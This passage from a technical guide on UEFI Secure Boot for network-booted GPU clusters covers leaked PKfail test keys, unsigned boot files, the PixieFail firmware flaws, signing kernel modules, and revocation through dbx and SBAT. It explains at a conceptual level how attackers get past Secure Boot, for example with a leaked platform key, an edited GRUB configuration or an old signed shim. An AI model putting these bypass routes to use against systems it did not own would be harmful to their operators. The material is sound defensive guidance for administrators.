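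On Dell servers, administrators can change the keys remotely through the BMC, which makes custom keys practical for thousands of nodes. The same feature may let someone with stolen BMC credentials replace the PK without having its private key. The UEFI Forum warns server makers to consider this risk when they design the BMC.

### PKfail: test keys in shipped products

The whole scheme depends on keeping the PK's private key secret. In July 2024 Binarly disclosed that hundreds of products had shipped with test keys as their PK, and named the problem PKfail. The firmware supplier AMI had generated most of these keys for development and expected device makers to replace them before production. Many of the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP".

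Some makers shipped the test keys anyway. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that nothing in the firmware checks for such a warning. Secure Boot accepted a test key like any other key, and the machines appeared to work normally.

One of the private keys then leaked. *PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024) traced the leak to a GitHub repository created in January 2023. The Internet Archive saved a copy in April, the owner deleted the repository in May, and AMI had the remaining copies on GitHub taken down in June. Makers had used the key in firmware since 2018 and were still doing so in new releases in 2024.

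An attacker with the leaked key and administrator access to an affected node can authorise a new KEK, use it to add a certificate to db, and then boot malicious software with Secure Boot still on. *Secure Boot rendered useless* (zohaibahd) puts the number of product models affected by the leaked key at more than 200. *PKfail* (Security Boulevard, 2024) lists 813 products with test keys of any kind. AMI had supplied the other test keys to customers and prospective customers, so it is hard to know who has had access to them.

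Binarly's dataset contained 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years, and 10% of them used a non-production key. The share was 8% among images from the latest four years, so the problem had hardly declined. Binarly identified 22 such keys. It then opened a website where anyone could check an image, and found an untrusted key in 791 of the 10,095 uploads, or about 8%. People who upload firmware to such a site may already suspect a problem, but the share is close to that in the original dataset. The uploads also revealed four new keys and 61 images with a test key from another supplier, Insyde.

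TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue* reported that the flaw had been "hiding in plain sight for 12 years", which would date it to 2012. Matrosov and Pagani found that CVE-2016-5247 had already described the same problem in 2016, so it was known for at least part of that time. Phoenix, a competitor of AMI, told the CERT Coordination Center that every independent firmware supplier had had at least one customer ship test keys.

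Several server makers confirmed that they were affected. Fujitsu identified its data-centre servers. Intel said the listed products were no longer supported, so their owners may never get a fix. In Supermicro's *PKFAIL* (2024), the company sorted its products by firmware date instead of model:

| Supermicro firmware released | Status |
|---|---|
| Before 2017 | All affected, and the products have reached end of life |
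| 2017 to December 2023 | Mostly fixed, with a few still affected through "human error" |
| 2024 onwards | Fixed |

The CERT Coordination Center still listed the status of Dell, HPE and Lenovo as unknown when it last revised its note in January 2025. Operators therefore have to check the key on every node rather than rely on a list of models. On Linux, `efi-readvar -v PK` prints the certificate, and a name containing "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP" identifies most test keys. Other test keys may lack the warning, so it is safer to compare the certificate with the one the maker says it uses. On servers that support it, reading the key through the BMC avoids relying on a kernel that may be compromised.

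The usual fix is a firmware update from the server's maker. The firmware stores its default PK separately from the enrolled one, so the operator should check after the update that the enrolled key has changed. If no update exists, the operator can enrol its own PK or use a replacement tool that Microsoft and its partners published through the CERT Coordination Center. Replacing the PK does not remove anything an attacker has already added, so the operator should also compare KEK, db and dbx with known-good copies. A node with an operator-owned PK is safe from the leaked key, but restoring the factory keys on unfixed firmware can enrol the leaked key again.

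## Building a node image that boots over the network and loads GPU drivers

Secure Boot is easy to use on a machine that boots from its own disk with a distribution's standard kernel and drivers. Many GPU nodes instead download their operating system at every boot and need a GPU driver that didn't come with the kernel. Secure Boot checks only part of that download, and when Secure Boot is on, the kernel normally rejects a driver without a trusted signature.

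### What a node downloads

Network boot suits clusters because thousands of nodes need the same software, and one copy on a boot server is easier to maintain than a copy on every disk. The older method is PXE (Preboot Execution Environment), which Intel introduced in 1998. *UEFI network boot* (2024) explains how a Linux machine starts this way with Secure Boot on:

1. The firmware sends a DHCP request. The reply contains an IP address for the node, the address of the boot server and the name of a boot file.
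2. The firmware downloads the boot file over TFTP, a simple protocol with no encryption or authentication. The file is shim, and the firmware checks its signature.
3. Shim downloads GRUB and checks its signature.
4. GRUB downloads a configuration file, which names the kernel and contains the kernel command line (the settings that the kernel reads at startup).
5. GRUB downloads the kernel and the initial file system, and starts the kernel if its signature is valid.

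The initial file system then usually fetches a root image, which contains the rest of the operating system.

Shim, GRUB and the kernel are signed, but the other files usually aren't. An attacker who controls the boot server, or who answers the DHCP request first, can change the configuration file or the initial file system. The node then runs a genuine kernel with Secure Boot on, and that kernel runs the attacker's programs as root.

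In UEFI HTTP boot, the firmware downloads the boot file from a web address in the DHCP reply. If the address uses HTTPS, the firmware checks the server's certificate against a certificate authority that the operator has enrolled in the firmware. This stops others on the network from altering the file in transit, but a compromised boot server can still send an altered file over a valid connection. The initial file system needs its own trusted certificates to fetch the root image over HTTPS.

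### One signature for the kernel and its surroundings

A Unified Kernel Image (UKI) is a single file that contains the kernel, the initial file system, the command line and a small program that starts the kernel. One signature covers everything in the file. The firmware can download a UKI as its boot file and start it without a bootloader.

The operator has to include all three parts, because UAPI Group's format specification, *UAPI.5 Unified Kernel Images (UKI)*, requires only the kernel. A UKI that contains a command line ignores any other while Secure Boot is on, but if it has none, the loader may accept one from elsewhere.

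Booting a UKI directly requires the operator's certificate to be in db. A node with factory keys has to boot through shim, which is hardcoded to load GRUB next, according to Insinuator's *Setting up Secure Boot on Gentoo Linux* (2025). Unpatched GRUB then checks the UKI against the firmware's keys and ignores any MOK. Red Hat and Canonical have patched their versions of GRUB, while Insinuator used systemd-boot instead.

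The root image is normally too large to put in the UKI, but its hash can go in the signed command line. Linux's dm-verity divides an image into blocks and builds a tree of hashes over them. The hash at the top of the tree depends on the contents of every block, and the kernel checks each block as it reads it. A talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM (2025) presented a similar design based on composefs, which identifies each file by its hash. That design also puts the hash of the whole image in the command line.

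| What the node receives | PXE with shim and GRUB | Signed UKI containing the root image's hash |
|---|---|---|
| DHCP reply | Unsigned | Unsigned |
| Bootloader | Signed | Not needed |
| Boot script or GRUB configuration | Usually unsigned | Not needed |
| Kernel | Signed | Signed |
| Kernel command line | Usually unsigned | Covered by the UKI's signature |
| Initial file system | Usually unsigned | Covered by the UKI's signature |
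| Root image | Usually unsigned | Must match the hash in the signed command line |

An attacker who forges the DHCP reply can then only stop the node from booting or direct it to another file that its firmware trusts.

The root image needs its own check even when the UKI is signed. IronCore's *Create UKI* puts the root image's web address in the command line, but signing that address only fixes where the node downloads the image from, not what the image contains. The Linux service manager systemd can download a root image from the server that supplied the UKI. It checks a signature on the download by default, but every root-image example in its manual page, *systemd-import-generator(8)*, sets `verify=no`. The same page warns against deploying a system with validation disabled. An operator who copies one of these examples therefore needs dm-verity or something equivalent to check the image.

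Garden Linux, a distribution for cloud servers, puts the root file system inside the UKI. Garden Linux's *Secure Boot and Trusted Boot* says this gives full protection with almost no extra overhead. The overhead may be higher for a GPU node, because the firmware has to load the whole file into memory and the format limits the file to 4 GB, which CUDA libraries and other tools can fill quickly. Garden Linux also halts if it finds Secure Boot off. This catches a misconfigured node, but an attacker who has turned Secure Boot off can boot a copy of the image without the check.

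A fixed command line is inconvenient when nodes need different settings. Most of these settings can come from DHCP or from the provisioning service once the node is running. For the rest, the UKI format allows add-ons and profiles. Add-ons are small signed files that can add to the command line or the initial file system, and profiles are alternative sets of contents within one UKI. The UKI's signature covers every profile but not the choice between them, so a production image should not include a profile that opens a debugging shell. Signed debugging add-ons are risky for the same reason.

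### iPXE and nodes that keep nothing

Many provisioning systems use iPXE, a scriptable network bootloader. For years it had no signature that factory-installed keys could verify. According to a feature request in Red Hat's issue tracker, customers increasingly wanted Secure Boot but had to turn it off during provisioning because iPXE was unsigned.

Microsoft has since signed a shim for iPXE. Stappers (2025), in *FYI*, passed on the announcement by its developer Michael Brown, who expected no other vendor to submit one. To use the shim, an operator points the DHCP server at `ipxe-shim.efi`. The shim loads the signed iPXE, which then runs the script `autoexec.ipxe` from the same directory. iPXE's *UEFI Secure Boot* warns that the signed version lacks several features and that operators can't build their own version for Secure Boot.

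Signed iPXE lets an existing provisioning system work with Secure Boot on, but it doesn't protect the kernel command line or the initial file system, because anyone with write access to the boot server can edit the plain-text iPXE script that sets them. If the script starts a signed UKI, the UKI's signature covers both.

System Transparency, an open-source project, handles the download inside Linux instead. Its bootloader, stboot, usually runs as the first program in a small initial file system. According to the project, stboot downloads an operating system package, checks its signatures against a trust policy, and boots it. The trust policy also sets how many valid signatures a package needs. If it requires two, someone who steals one signing key can't produce a package that nodes will accept. The trust policy needs protection too, which the operator can provide by putting it in a signed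 UKI with stboot. If the first kernel is in lockdown mode, described below, it also requires a trusted signature on the second kernel.

The VPN company Mullvad runs stboot on servers without disks, which keep nothing after a restart and download everything again. An intruder's changes to the operating system are therefore lost at the next boot, though changes to the firmware survive. Most GPU nodes have local disks for caching data. Garden Linux's default for its writable partition would suit them, because the node creates a new random encryption key at each boot, which makes the old contents unreadable.

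### PixieFail: attacks before the first signature check

The firmware has to read messages from the network before it has a file to check. *PixieFAIL*, published in January 2024 by the French security company Quarkslab, describes nine flaws in the network code of EDK II, the open-source UEFI implementation that many makers use as the basis for their firmware.

Five of the flaws are memory errors in the handling of malformed IPv6 messages. Three let an attacker write past the end of a buffer, and two make the firmware read past the end of a message. Another two cause an infinite loop, so the node never finishes booting. The remaining two make connection numbers and message identifiers predictable, which helps an attacker hijack a connection or forge a reply.

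The attacker could exploit the flaws without a password from the local network of a machine with PXE enabled, and Quarkslab found that some could also be exploited from other networks. In a cluster, the attacker could be an intruder on one node waiting for its neighbours to reboot. TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, thought three of the flaws could easily be used to run code, because EDK II doesn't officially use the standard defenses that make such errors harder to exploit. That code would run inside the firmware before Secure Boot checked the boot file, so a signed UKI wouldn't stop it.

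TianoCore fixed the memory errors and infinite loops in February 2024 and the predictable numbers in May. Operators receive the fixes through firmware updates from their server makers. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024) lists AMI, Insyde, Intel, Phoenix and Fujitsu's data-centre servers as affected. In October 2024 the status of Dell, HPE and Lenovo was still unknown.

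Quarkslab had reported the flaws in August 2023 and postponed publication several times. Microsoft asked it to wait until May 2024, and an EDK II developer argued that a fix usually takes months to reach customers' machines. Quarkslab objected that no maker had committed to a release date and that customers didn't know they were at risk. Operators can't count on having a firmware fix when flaws like these become public, so they need to protect the boot network in advance.

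CERT/CC advises operators to disable PXE where they don't use it, isolate the boot network, and configure switches to block unauthorised DHCP servers. Ideally, nodes on the boot network can reach the boot server but not each other. If they boot over IPv4, turning off IPv6 network boot should avoid the memory errors and infinite loops. CERT/CC also recommends that firmware suppliers move to HTTPS boot. HTTPS helps protect downloads from hijacking, but it wouldn't have prevented the overflows, because the firmware still uses DHCP before connecting.

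### Why the kernel rejects a GPU driver

Most Linux drivers are kernel modules, code files that the kernel loads while running. A module has full control of the kernel, so Secure Boot would achieve little if root could load any module. The kernel can require each module to be signed and check the signature against its trusted certificates. Some of these certificates are built into the kernel file, and others come from the MOK list.

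Lockdown mode enforces this check. Root can normally alter a running kernel by writing to its memory, loading a module or starting a different kernel from within it. In lockdown's integrity mode, the kernel blocks direct writes and accepts only signed modules and signed replacement kernels. A stricter mode, confidentiality, also stops root from reading kernel memory, which breaks some debugging tools. Distribution kernels generally turn lockdown on when Secure Boot is enabled. The kernel.org kernel doesn't, so an operator that builds its own kernel from that source has to turn lockdown on explicitly.

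NVIDIA's driver is not part of the Linux kernel and is often installed with DKMS, a tool that compiles the driver on the machine itself and recompiles it after each kernel update. The resulting module has no signature that the kernel trusts, so it doesn't load. Broadcom's *Failed to install Nvidia driver on Linux virtual machine* documents the error from NVIDIA's installer. In *GPU driver does not work with Secure Boot enabled*, Poniecki-Klotz reported the same problem on Kubernetes workers, where an automated setup installed an improperly signed driver that didn't load after a restart.

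AMD's driver, amdgpu, is part of the Linux kernel, so distributions ship a signed copy with each kernel. AMD also offers newer versions as a DKMS package for ROCm, its computing software. These have the same problem as NVIDIA's driver, as do some InfiniBand drivers and the clients for storage systems such as Lustre. A single unsigned module among these can leave a node unable to run its workloads.

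### Where the driver's signature can come from

The easiest option is to use modules that the distribution has signed. Red Hat now compiles and signs NVIDIA's open-source kernel modules for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. NVIDIA says these install without extra key enrolment, while the older precompiled driver still needs it. NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPUs require the open-source modules.

On Ubuntu, Canonical signs the modules. According to NVIDIA's *Installing Precompiled and Canonical Signed Drivers on Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04*, the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's tool for managing drivers on Kubernetes nodes, requires Canonical's signed drivers when Secure Boot is on. Administrators select them by adding `-signed` to the driver version. The page lists only driver branches 470, 510 and 515, which are several years old, so administrators should check that a signed package exists for the branch they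 need.

A prebuilt module fits only one kernel version. If a security update to the kernel arrives before the matching driver, the operator has to delay the update or run without GPUs. For the older, proprietary driver, NVIDIA's *Precompiled Kernel Modules Packaging and Deployment on RHEL8 with Modularity Streams* explains that distributing a module already linked to the kernel would violate the kernel's licence, so the package contains the unlinked parts and a separate signature. The node links the parts into a module identical to the one that was signed and attaches the signature.

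An operator that needs a different kernel or driver version can sign modules in its own build system, so the private key never needs to be on a node. NVIDIA's installer has options for signing modules, though a user in the forum thread *Signing Nvidia Drivers* had trouble getting them to work inside the GPU Operator's driver container. According to *Pre-built NVIDIA Open Kernel Modules*, Project Resistor prebuilds NVIDIA's open modules for Fedora and signs them with a key in Amazon's key management service.

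DKMS can sign modules automatically if the signing key is kept on the machine. *Fedora 43/42/41 Secure Boot*, a guide for individual users, sets it up this way so that the driver keeps working after kernel updates. This is reasonable on a workstation, but on a cluster node an intruder with root could use that key to sign a malicious module, and the kernel would accept it. If every node had the same key, the module would load on all of them.

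If a kernel doesn't already trust the operator's certificate, the certificate has to be enrolled as a Machine Owner Key (MOK), which takes a step at the console of every node. At five minutes a node, 4,000 nodes would take 333 hours. Scripting the step reduces the work, but MokManager times out after a short wait, so a badly timed script leaves the node running without the key. Enrollment has to be repeated whenever the motherboard or the key is replaced. An operator that compiles its own kernel can avoid all this by building the certificate into it.

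Google Cloud's *Configure secure kernel module loading* describes a policy under which Google Kubernetes Engine nodes load only modules signed by Google, so Google rather than the customer decides which modules can load. The same page describes Google's image for GPU nodes as less restrictive, which suggests that GPU drivers have needed exceptions there too.

### The case for turning Secure Boot off

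The Dell boot log in NVIDIA's NICo manual came from a machine with Secure Boot off. According to NVIDIA, the log has separate entries for the image's kernel, command line and initial file system, which suggests a UKI. One signature could have covered all three, but the firmware wasn't checking signatures. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how many clusters run this way.

The iPXE developers argue for disabling Secure Boot, which they call "a form of pay-to-play security theatre". They say that malicious code can still run under it and that getting into the signing system costs upwards of $50,000. They also say it makes machines more complex and less reliable, and stops owners from running code they have built themselves.

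Much of this is true of factory keys, which let any Linux vendor with a signed shim supply the kernel. But iPXE makes an exception for owners who manage their own keys, though it considers this laborious. That is true for one machine, but a cluster operator prepares the keys and the build process once and uses them on thousands of nodes. The operator can then run whatever it builds without paying Microsoft for a signature. The complaint about reliability is fair, since a mistake in db can stop every node of one model from booting.

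Secure Boot still adds protection when operators use remote attestation. A node with the wrong kernel fails attestation and receives no secrets, which is a better argument for omitting Secure Boot, particularly on nodes without disks. But the wrong kernel still runs and can attack other machines on the boot network, which PixieFail showed to be a real risk. Turning off Secure Boot on a distribution kernel usually turns off lockdown too, so root can load any module after a clean boot, and the boot measurements won't reveal it. The NSA (2025) calls Secure Boot vital for limiting what a machine can boot. For an operator that already builds its own images, the extra work of signing them seems small enough to be worth doing.

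Turning Secure Boot off only for provisioning is a poor compromise, because someone has to turn it back on for every node and confirm that it worked. It is also easy to miss a node. StarlingX's *Use UEFI Secure Boot* explains that the cloud platform supports clusters in which only some nodes use Secure Boot. This is useful during a migration, but a node accidentally left with Secure Boot off will keep working like the others.

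### A worked build

This example assumes NVIDIA GPUs and nodes that have the operator's own PK, KEK and db, plus Microsoft's option ROM certificate. It uses no shim, GRUB or MOK.

1. **Kernel.** Compile the kernel with the operator's module-signing certificate built in (`CONFIG_SYSTEM_TRUSTED_KEYS`), mandatory module signatures and lockdown in integrity mode. An operator content with Red Hat's kernel and its signed NVIDIA modules can use those and go to step 3.
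2. **Drivers.** Compile NVIDIA's open modules and any network or storage modules against exactly this kernel. Sign each with the kernel's `sign-file` tool, using a key that stays on the signing server.
3. **Root image.** Build a read-only image with the modules, NVIDIA's libraries and the scheduler agent. Leave out passwords and keys, since anyone on the boot network may be able to download it. Run `veritysetup format`, which creates the hash tree and prints the root hash.
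4. **Initial file system.** Include the network card's driver, the certificate for the boot server and a script or service that downloads the root image and opens it with dm-verity.
5. **UKI.** Combine and sign the parts with ukify, the tool that Arch Linux's *ukify(1)* documents:

```
ukify build --linux=vmlinuz --initrd=initrd.img \
  --cmdline="roothash=<root hash> ro" \
  --secureboot-private-key=db.key \
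  --secureboot-certificate=db.crt \
  --output=node.efi
```

6. **Boot server.** Put the UKI and root image on an HTTPS server, and enrol the server's certificate authority in each node's firmware. Set the DHCP server to return the UKI's address.
7. **First node.** Boot one node of each model. `mokutil --sb-state` should report that Secure Boot is enabled, `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown` should show integrity mode, and `nvidia-smi` should list every GPU. On Kubernetes, turn off driver installation in the GPU Operator, or it may try to install a second driver.

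The db key in this command is a file for the sake of brevity. In production it belongs in a hardware security module.

Before the rollout, the operator should also check that the firmware refuses an unsigned UKI and that the kernel refuses an unsigned module. A changed root image is harder to test because dm-verity checks a block only when the node reads it. If the change is in a rarely used file, the node may boot normally and report an error hours later.

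Every kernel or driver update needs a new UKI, but the firmware will still accept the old ones because their signatures remain valid. An attacker who controls the boot server could therefore boot nodes from an old image with a known vulnerability until the operator adds that image's hash to dbx.

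## Revoking boot software that turns out to be vulnerable

Old bootloaders, like old node images, keep their valid signatures, so an intruder with root on a node can install one and exploit a bug that the vendor fixed long ago. This works even if the node has never used that bootloader, as long as db trusts its signer. The vendor's fix therefore gives little protection until every node also rejects the old copies.

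### BootHole

BootHole (CVE-2020-10713) is a bug in GRUB that Eclypsium (2020) disclosed in July of that year. GRUB reads its settings from a text file, `grub.cfg`, which normally has no signature. GRUB should have halted when an item in this file was too long for its buffer, but it only printed an error message and copied the item anyway, overwriting the memory beyond the buffer. An attacker could use this to take control of GRUB and alter the kernel before it started. Every signature check still passed, because the attacker had changed only the unsigned file.

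The attacker needs administrator rights to edit `grub.cfg` on a node with a local disk, but only needs control of the boot server if the node downloads the file. Nearly every signed copy of GRUB had the bug. Eclypsium reported one exception, a bootable tool whose maker had added its own signature check for the configuration file.

After BootHole, more researchers examined GRUB, and by the following spring they had found eight more vulnerabilities, which took 117 patches to fix, according to Eclypsium (2021). One of these, CVE-2021-3418, matters to operators with their own keys. If db contained the certificate that signed GRUB, the firmware could start GRUB without shim, and GRUB would then load any kernel without checking its signature. The kernel would still turn on lockdown, so the node would look protected. Another, CVE-2020-14372, let an attacker with administrator rights turn lockdown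 off.

New versions of GRUB fixed these bugs, but existing shims would still start the old versions, because a shim accepts anything signed with its vendor's certificate. Red Hat explains that the revocation therefore had to cover every shim that trusted a vulnerable GRUB, which for Red Hat Enterprise Linux meant all shims older than version 15.4. The revocation files came out on 29 April 2021, nine months after BootHole.

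### How dbx fills up

Microsoft revokes vulnerable boot files by adding the hash of each one to dbx. It could in theory revoke a certificate instead, which would block everything signed with it. But according to the shim project's *SBAT.md*, even the lower-level certificates under Microsoft's authority are typically each used to sign a year's worth of files, including option ROMs, so revoking a certificate would disable too much working hardware.

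The revocations for BootHole added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to dbx, which took up about 10 kB of the 32 kB that machines typically reserve for it. Each SHA-256 entry needs 48 bytes (32 for the hash and 16 to identify its owner), so the hashes account for 7.2 kB and the certificates for most of the rest. With earlier revocations, dbx could reach almost 15 kB. The full 32 kB has room for fewer than 700 hashes, and revoking the vulnerable versions after one bug in a program that dozens of vendors build and sign can use up a large share of that space.

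fwupd's documentation shows how the list has grown. Microsoft's list for x64 machines had 77 hashes in August 2016, 190 in July 2020 and 371 in May 2023. Some older devices didn't have enough memory for the BootHole revocations, according to the NSA. The same happened on many devices with BlackLotus, a bootkit that exploited old Windows bootloaders. Red Hat's issue tracker lists one dbx update against BlackLotus at 21.2 kB.

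### Machines that stopped booting

Revocation can also stop a healthy machine from starting. In February 2020 Microsoft released an update that revoked a vulnerable bootloader from Kaspersky's rescue disk, more than six months after Kaspersky had released a fixed one. Machines from several makers reported errors and some no longer worked at all, so Microsoft withdrew the update.

The first BootHole fixes stopped some servers from booting before anyone had revoked the vulnerable software. Red Hat released new GRUB and shim packages on 29 July 2020, and some servers that installed them hung before the GRUB menu appeared. Red Hat's *System hangs after POST and the grub menu never loads* confirms the fault on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.8 and 8.2 and attributes it to the new shim. Red Hat added a warning to the advisory *RHSA-2020:3227* (2020) five days after the release. To repair a server, an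 administrator had to start it from installation media, connect it to the network and install a corrected shim. Repairing a cluster this way would take days if every node had been updated overnight.

With the 2021 revocations, if dbx was updated before the new shim was installed, the firmware would block the old shim, which the machine still needed to boot. Operating-system and hardware vendors were therefore told not to update dbx automatically. For machines already blocked this way, Red Hat advised adding the old shim's hash to db. Operators shouldn't count on this, because under the UEFI standard a match in dbx overrides a match in db. Turning Secure Boot off long enough to install the new shim is more likely to work.

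### SBAT: revoking by generation number

Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) replaces long lists of hashes with version numbers. Microsoft and the shim developers designed it after BootHole, and shim has supported it since version 15.3. It needs no change to the server's firmware, which would have taken years to reach existing machines.

Each file that supports SBAT has a signed section named `.sbat`, which lists components and a generation number for each. When a security fix is serious enough to revoke older versions, developers raise the component's number by one. The machine stores the lowest acceptable number for each component in a firmware variable, SbatLevel, which programs can change only during boot. Shim also has a built-in list of these minimums and uses whichever list is newer. At each boot, shim checks its own numbers first, then those of each file it loads, and refuses any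 file with a number below the minimum.

A component can have a global number and a product number. Suppose Vendor C ships a modified GRUB whose metadata contains `grub,3` and `grub.vendorc,1`. Researchers then find a bug in the original GRUB, and every vendor releases a fix marked `grub,4`. Vendor C merges the fix incorrectly, so its first new version is still vulnerable. It corrects the mistake in a second version marked `grub.vendorc,2`.

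| File | Minimum: `grub,3` | Minimum: `grub,4` | Minimum: `grub,4` and `grub.vendorc,2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor C's old GRUB (`grub,3`, `grub.vendorc,1`) | Starts | Blocked | Blocked |
| Vendor C's faulty fix (`grub,4`, `grub.vendorc,1`) | Starts | Starts | Blocked |
| Vendor C's corrected fix (`grub,4`, `grub.vendorc,2`) | Starts | Starts | Starts |
| Another vendor's fixed GRUB (`grub,4`) | Starts | Starts | Starts |

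Raising the global minimum from 3 to 4 revokes every vendor's old GRUB at once. The product number then blocks only Vendor C's faulty version, so the other vendors don't have to release theirs again. If a later bug raises the global minimum to 5, the policy no longer needs the line for Vendor C, because all of that vendor's earlier versions fail the global check.

SBAT saves a lot of space. The shim project's simplified policy, with one line each for the format, shim and GRUB, takes 21 bytes, and changing a 3 to a 4 doesn't make it any longer. But SBAT depends on vendors numbering their files accurately. If a vendor raises the number without including every fix, as Vendor C did by accident, the vulnerable file passes the check.

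### What SBAT cannot reach

Shims older than 15.3 do not support SBAT. An attacker can pair one with an old GRUB that it trusts, and neither program will check SbatLevel. Only dbx can block these shims, because the firmware checks dbx before running shim.

SBAT also has no effect on files that the firmware starts directly, such as option ROMs, UEFI shells and the UKI in the worked build above. Even if the UKI has a `.sbat` section, there is no shim to read it. An operator that boots this way can revoke images by adding their hashes to dbx. This is manageable, since a new image every two weeks for five years would come to 130 hashes, or about 6 kB. Alternatively, the operator can sign each year's images with a new certificate and delete the old one from db once every node runs an image signed with the new one, which revokes all of the old year's images together.

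SBAT only partly covers kernels. The shim project notes that SBAT can't revoke a kernel that has no SBAT metadata, so the vendor has to revoke the key that signed it. A running kernel can also start another kernel without going back through shim. The project expects SBAT to apply to kernels started this way eventually, but until then, blocking them also depends on revoking keys.

### The update that locked out Linux

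In August 2024 a Windows security update raised the SBAT minimum to block old, vulnerable shims. The update was supposed to skip machines that also had Linux installed, but Microsoft (2024) acknowledges that its detection missed some customised dual-boot setups. On those machines shim's own generation was below the new minimum, so shim stopped with the message "SBAT self-check failed: Security Policy Violation". Microsoft removed the SBAT setting from the September update.

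Few GPU nodes have Windows installed, but the same problem can affect them because all operating systems on a machine share one SbatLevel, and any of them can raise it. Microsoft also warned that older Linux installation images might stop booting. A cluster's rescue image that nobody has rebuilt for two years could have the same problem, and the operator may discover it only when a node needs the image. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) recommend reading a file's metadata with `objdump -s -j .sbat` and testing a policy before deploying it.

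### Eleven forgotten shims

Hash-based revocation works only for files that someone knows about. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (July 2026) describes 11 shims, all version 0.9 or older, that Microsoft had signed years earlier and never revoked. They came from Linux distributions such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2, CentOS 7.2 and Oracle Linux 7.2, and from disk-wiping software, PC diagnostics and the exam system of Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. An attacker could copy any of them to any machine that trusted Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate.

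The shims were dangerous mainly because of what they would load. Each trusted from a handful to nearly a hundred other programs, dated 2013 to 2025. ESET demonstrated an attack that needed no memory corruption, using Oracle's shim and a GRUB from Oracle Linux 7.1 that included a feature for starting unsigned kernels. Vendors should have left that feature out of signed copies, and CVE-2015-5281 had described the problem more than ten years earlier.

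Old shims can also undo an operator's own revocations. Shim has accepted MOKs since version 0.3 but has enforced the matching forbidden list only since 0.9. If an operator replaces a signing key and adds the old certificate to the forbidden list but leaves it on the allowed list, an attacker who brings shim 0.8 can still load anything signed with the old key. Deleting the old MOK from the allowed list prevents this.

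The shims had a bug of their own, now numbered CVE-2026-10797. The code that checked for revoked certificates and the code that verified signatures read the signature's length from different places, so an altered file could pass even if its certificate was in dbx. The shim developers had fixed this about ten years earlier without assigning it a CVE number, so anyone tracking vulnerabilities by number would have missed it.

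ESET reported its findings on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked all 11 shims by hash on 9 June, after one postponement. The expiry of the 2011 certificate later that month would not have blocked them, because firmware ignores expiry dates when it checks signatures. More such shims may exist, since public review of shims began in 2017 and, according to ESET, nobody has a full list of those Microsoft signed before then.

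A machine may run one of these shims even if its vendor says its firmware contains none of them. CERT/CC quotes such a statement from Gigabyte, which adds that its machines may still run one from a USB drive until their dbx is up to date. A node whose db contains only the operator's certificates and Microsoft's option ROM certificate would have rejected all 11 shims without an update.

### Shells signed by the machine's maker

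Nine days after Microsoft's revocation, CERT/CC published *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), also based on ESET's research. It lists 11 UEFI shells and one copy of GRUB. The shells allow much the same attack as the ones manufacturers had left in flash, but these are separate files, so dbx can block them.

The makers had signed these programs with their own certificates, not Microsoft's, so only machines whose db contains the maker's certificate are at risk. The revocations are therefore in vendor-specific dbx lists, and an operator that installs only Microsoft's list may leave a maker's shell usable on that maker's machines.

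Supermicro told CERT/CC that the problem did not apply to its products. Dell, HPE and Lenovo had not replied by publication. AMD declined to assign a CVE number because the affected product was out of support. Gigabyte promised to remove its program from its firmware update packages, but copies already downloaded remain usable until dbx blocks them.

### Where dbx updates come from

| What the operator wants to block | How | Who issues the revocation |
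|---|---|---|
| A vulnerable GRUB, or a shim from 15.3 onwards | SBAT minimum | The shim project sets the policy, which arrives with a new shim, through fwupd or with Windows |
| A shim older than 15.3 | Hash in dbx | Microsoft |
| A shell signed by the server's maker | Hash in dbx | The maker |
| An operator-signed UKI | Hash in dbx, or removal of the certificate from db | The operator |

Microsoft publishes its current dbx list in a GitHub repository. Windows machines get it through Windows Update, and Linux machines usually get it through fwupd, which downloads it from the Linux Vendor Firmware Service. Some manufacturers also include a list in firmware updates, but according to fwupd's documentation this is now less common because a machine whose bootloader has not been updated can then fail to boot.

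The UEFI Forum's *Access to the UEFI Revocation List Files* (2023) is another source, but in September 2024 it still offered files from May 2023. Microsoft's repository is the better choice, and CERT/CC recommends it.

Two up-to-date nodes can have different dbx lists. Microsoft sometimes removes hashes from its list, probably to save space, but its updates only add entries to a machine's dbx. A node that has installed every update therefore keeps hashes that a new node never receives. For this reason, fwupd identifies a list by its last entry and not by the number of entries, and operators should check that each node has all the required hashes rather than expect every dbx to be identical.

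Differences in software version can also leave some nodes less protected than others. A customer reported to Red Hat that Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 8.10 could not install the November 2024 dbx list because its fwupd was too old, while RHEL 9 could. In a cluster running both, the RHEL 8.10 nodes would have lacked the new list.

For nodes that have only the operator's own KEK, the operator has to pick out the hashes that apply and sign the update itself.

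### Rolling out a revocation

The steps come in the same order for a cluster as for a single machine, but a mistake can take down every node of the same hardware model.

1. **Inventory.** For each node, record the Secure Boot state, the certificates in db, the contents of dbx, the SBAT minimum and the versions of shim and GRUB. Linux shows the SBAT minimum in the read-only variable SbatLevelRT. Include the boot server's files, rescue images and installation media. CERT/CC's `uefi-dbx-audit` script reports which revocations a Linux machine is missing.
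2. **Update the bootloaders.** Install the new shim and GRUB on the nodes with local disks and on the boot server, and rebuild the rescue images. If the new files need a new certificate, add it to db first. Restart a few nodes of each model before continuing, because the new bootloader may itself be faulty, as Red Hat's was in 2020.
3. **Compare hashes.** Check every boot file still in use against the new dbx list. fwupd does part of this automatically. fwupd's *Blocked executable in the ESP* explains that it examines the files on the EFI system partition and refuses to install a list that would block one of them. But a node that boots over the network may have nothing on that partition, so fwupd finds no conflict even if the boot server still sends the old shim. The operator has to check the boot server's files separately.
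4. **Prepare for the new measurements.** A change to dbx also changes PCR 7, so update the verifier's reference values and any disk keys tied to that register beforehand. Otherwise healthy nodes may fail attestation or be unable to unlock their disks.
5. **Update dbx in stages.** Start with one node of each model, then perhaps 1% of the cluster, then 10%, then the rest. Wait for each group to restart and run jobs before starting the next. With 4,000 nodes, a fault that appears at the 1% stage affects about 40 of them.
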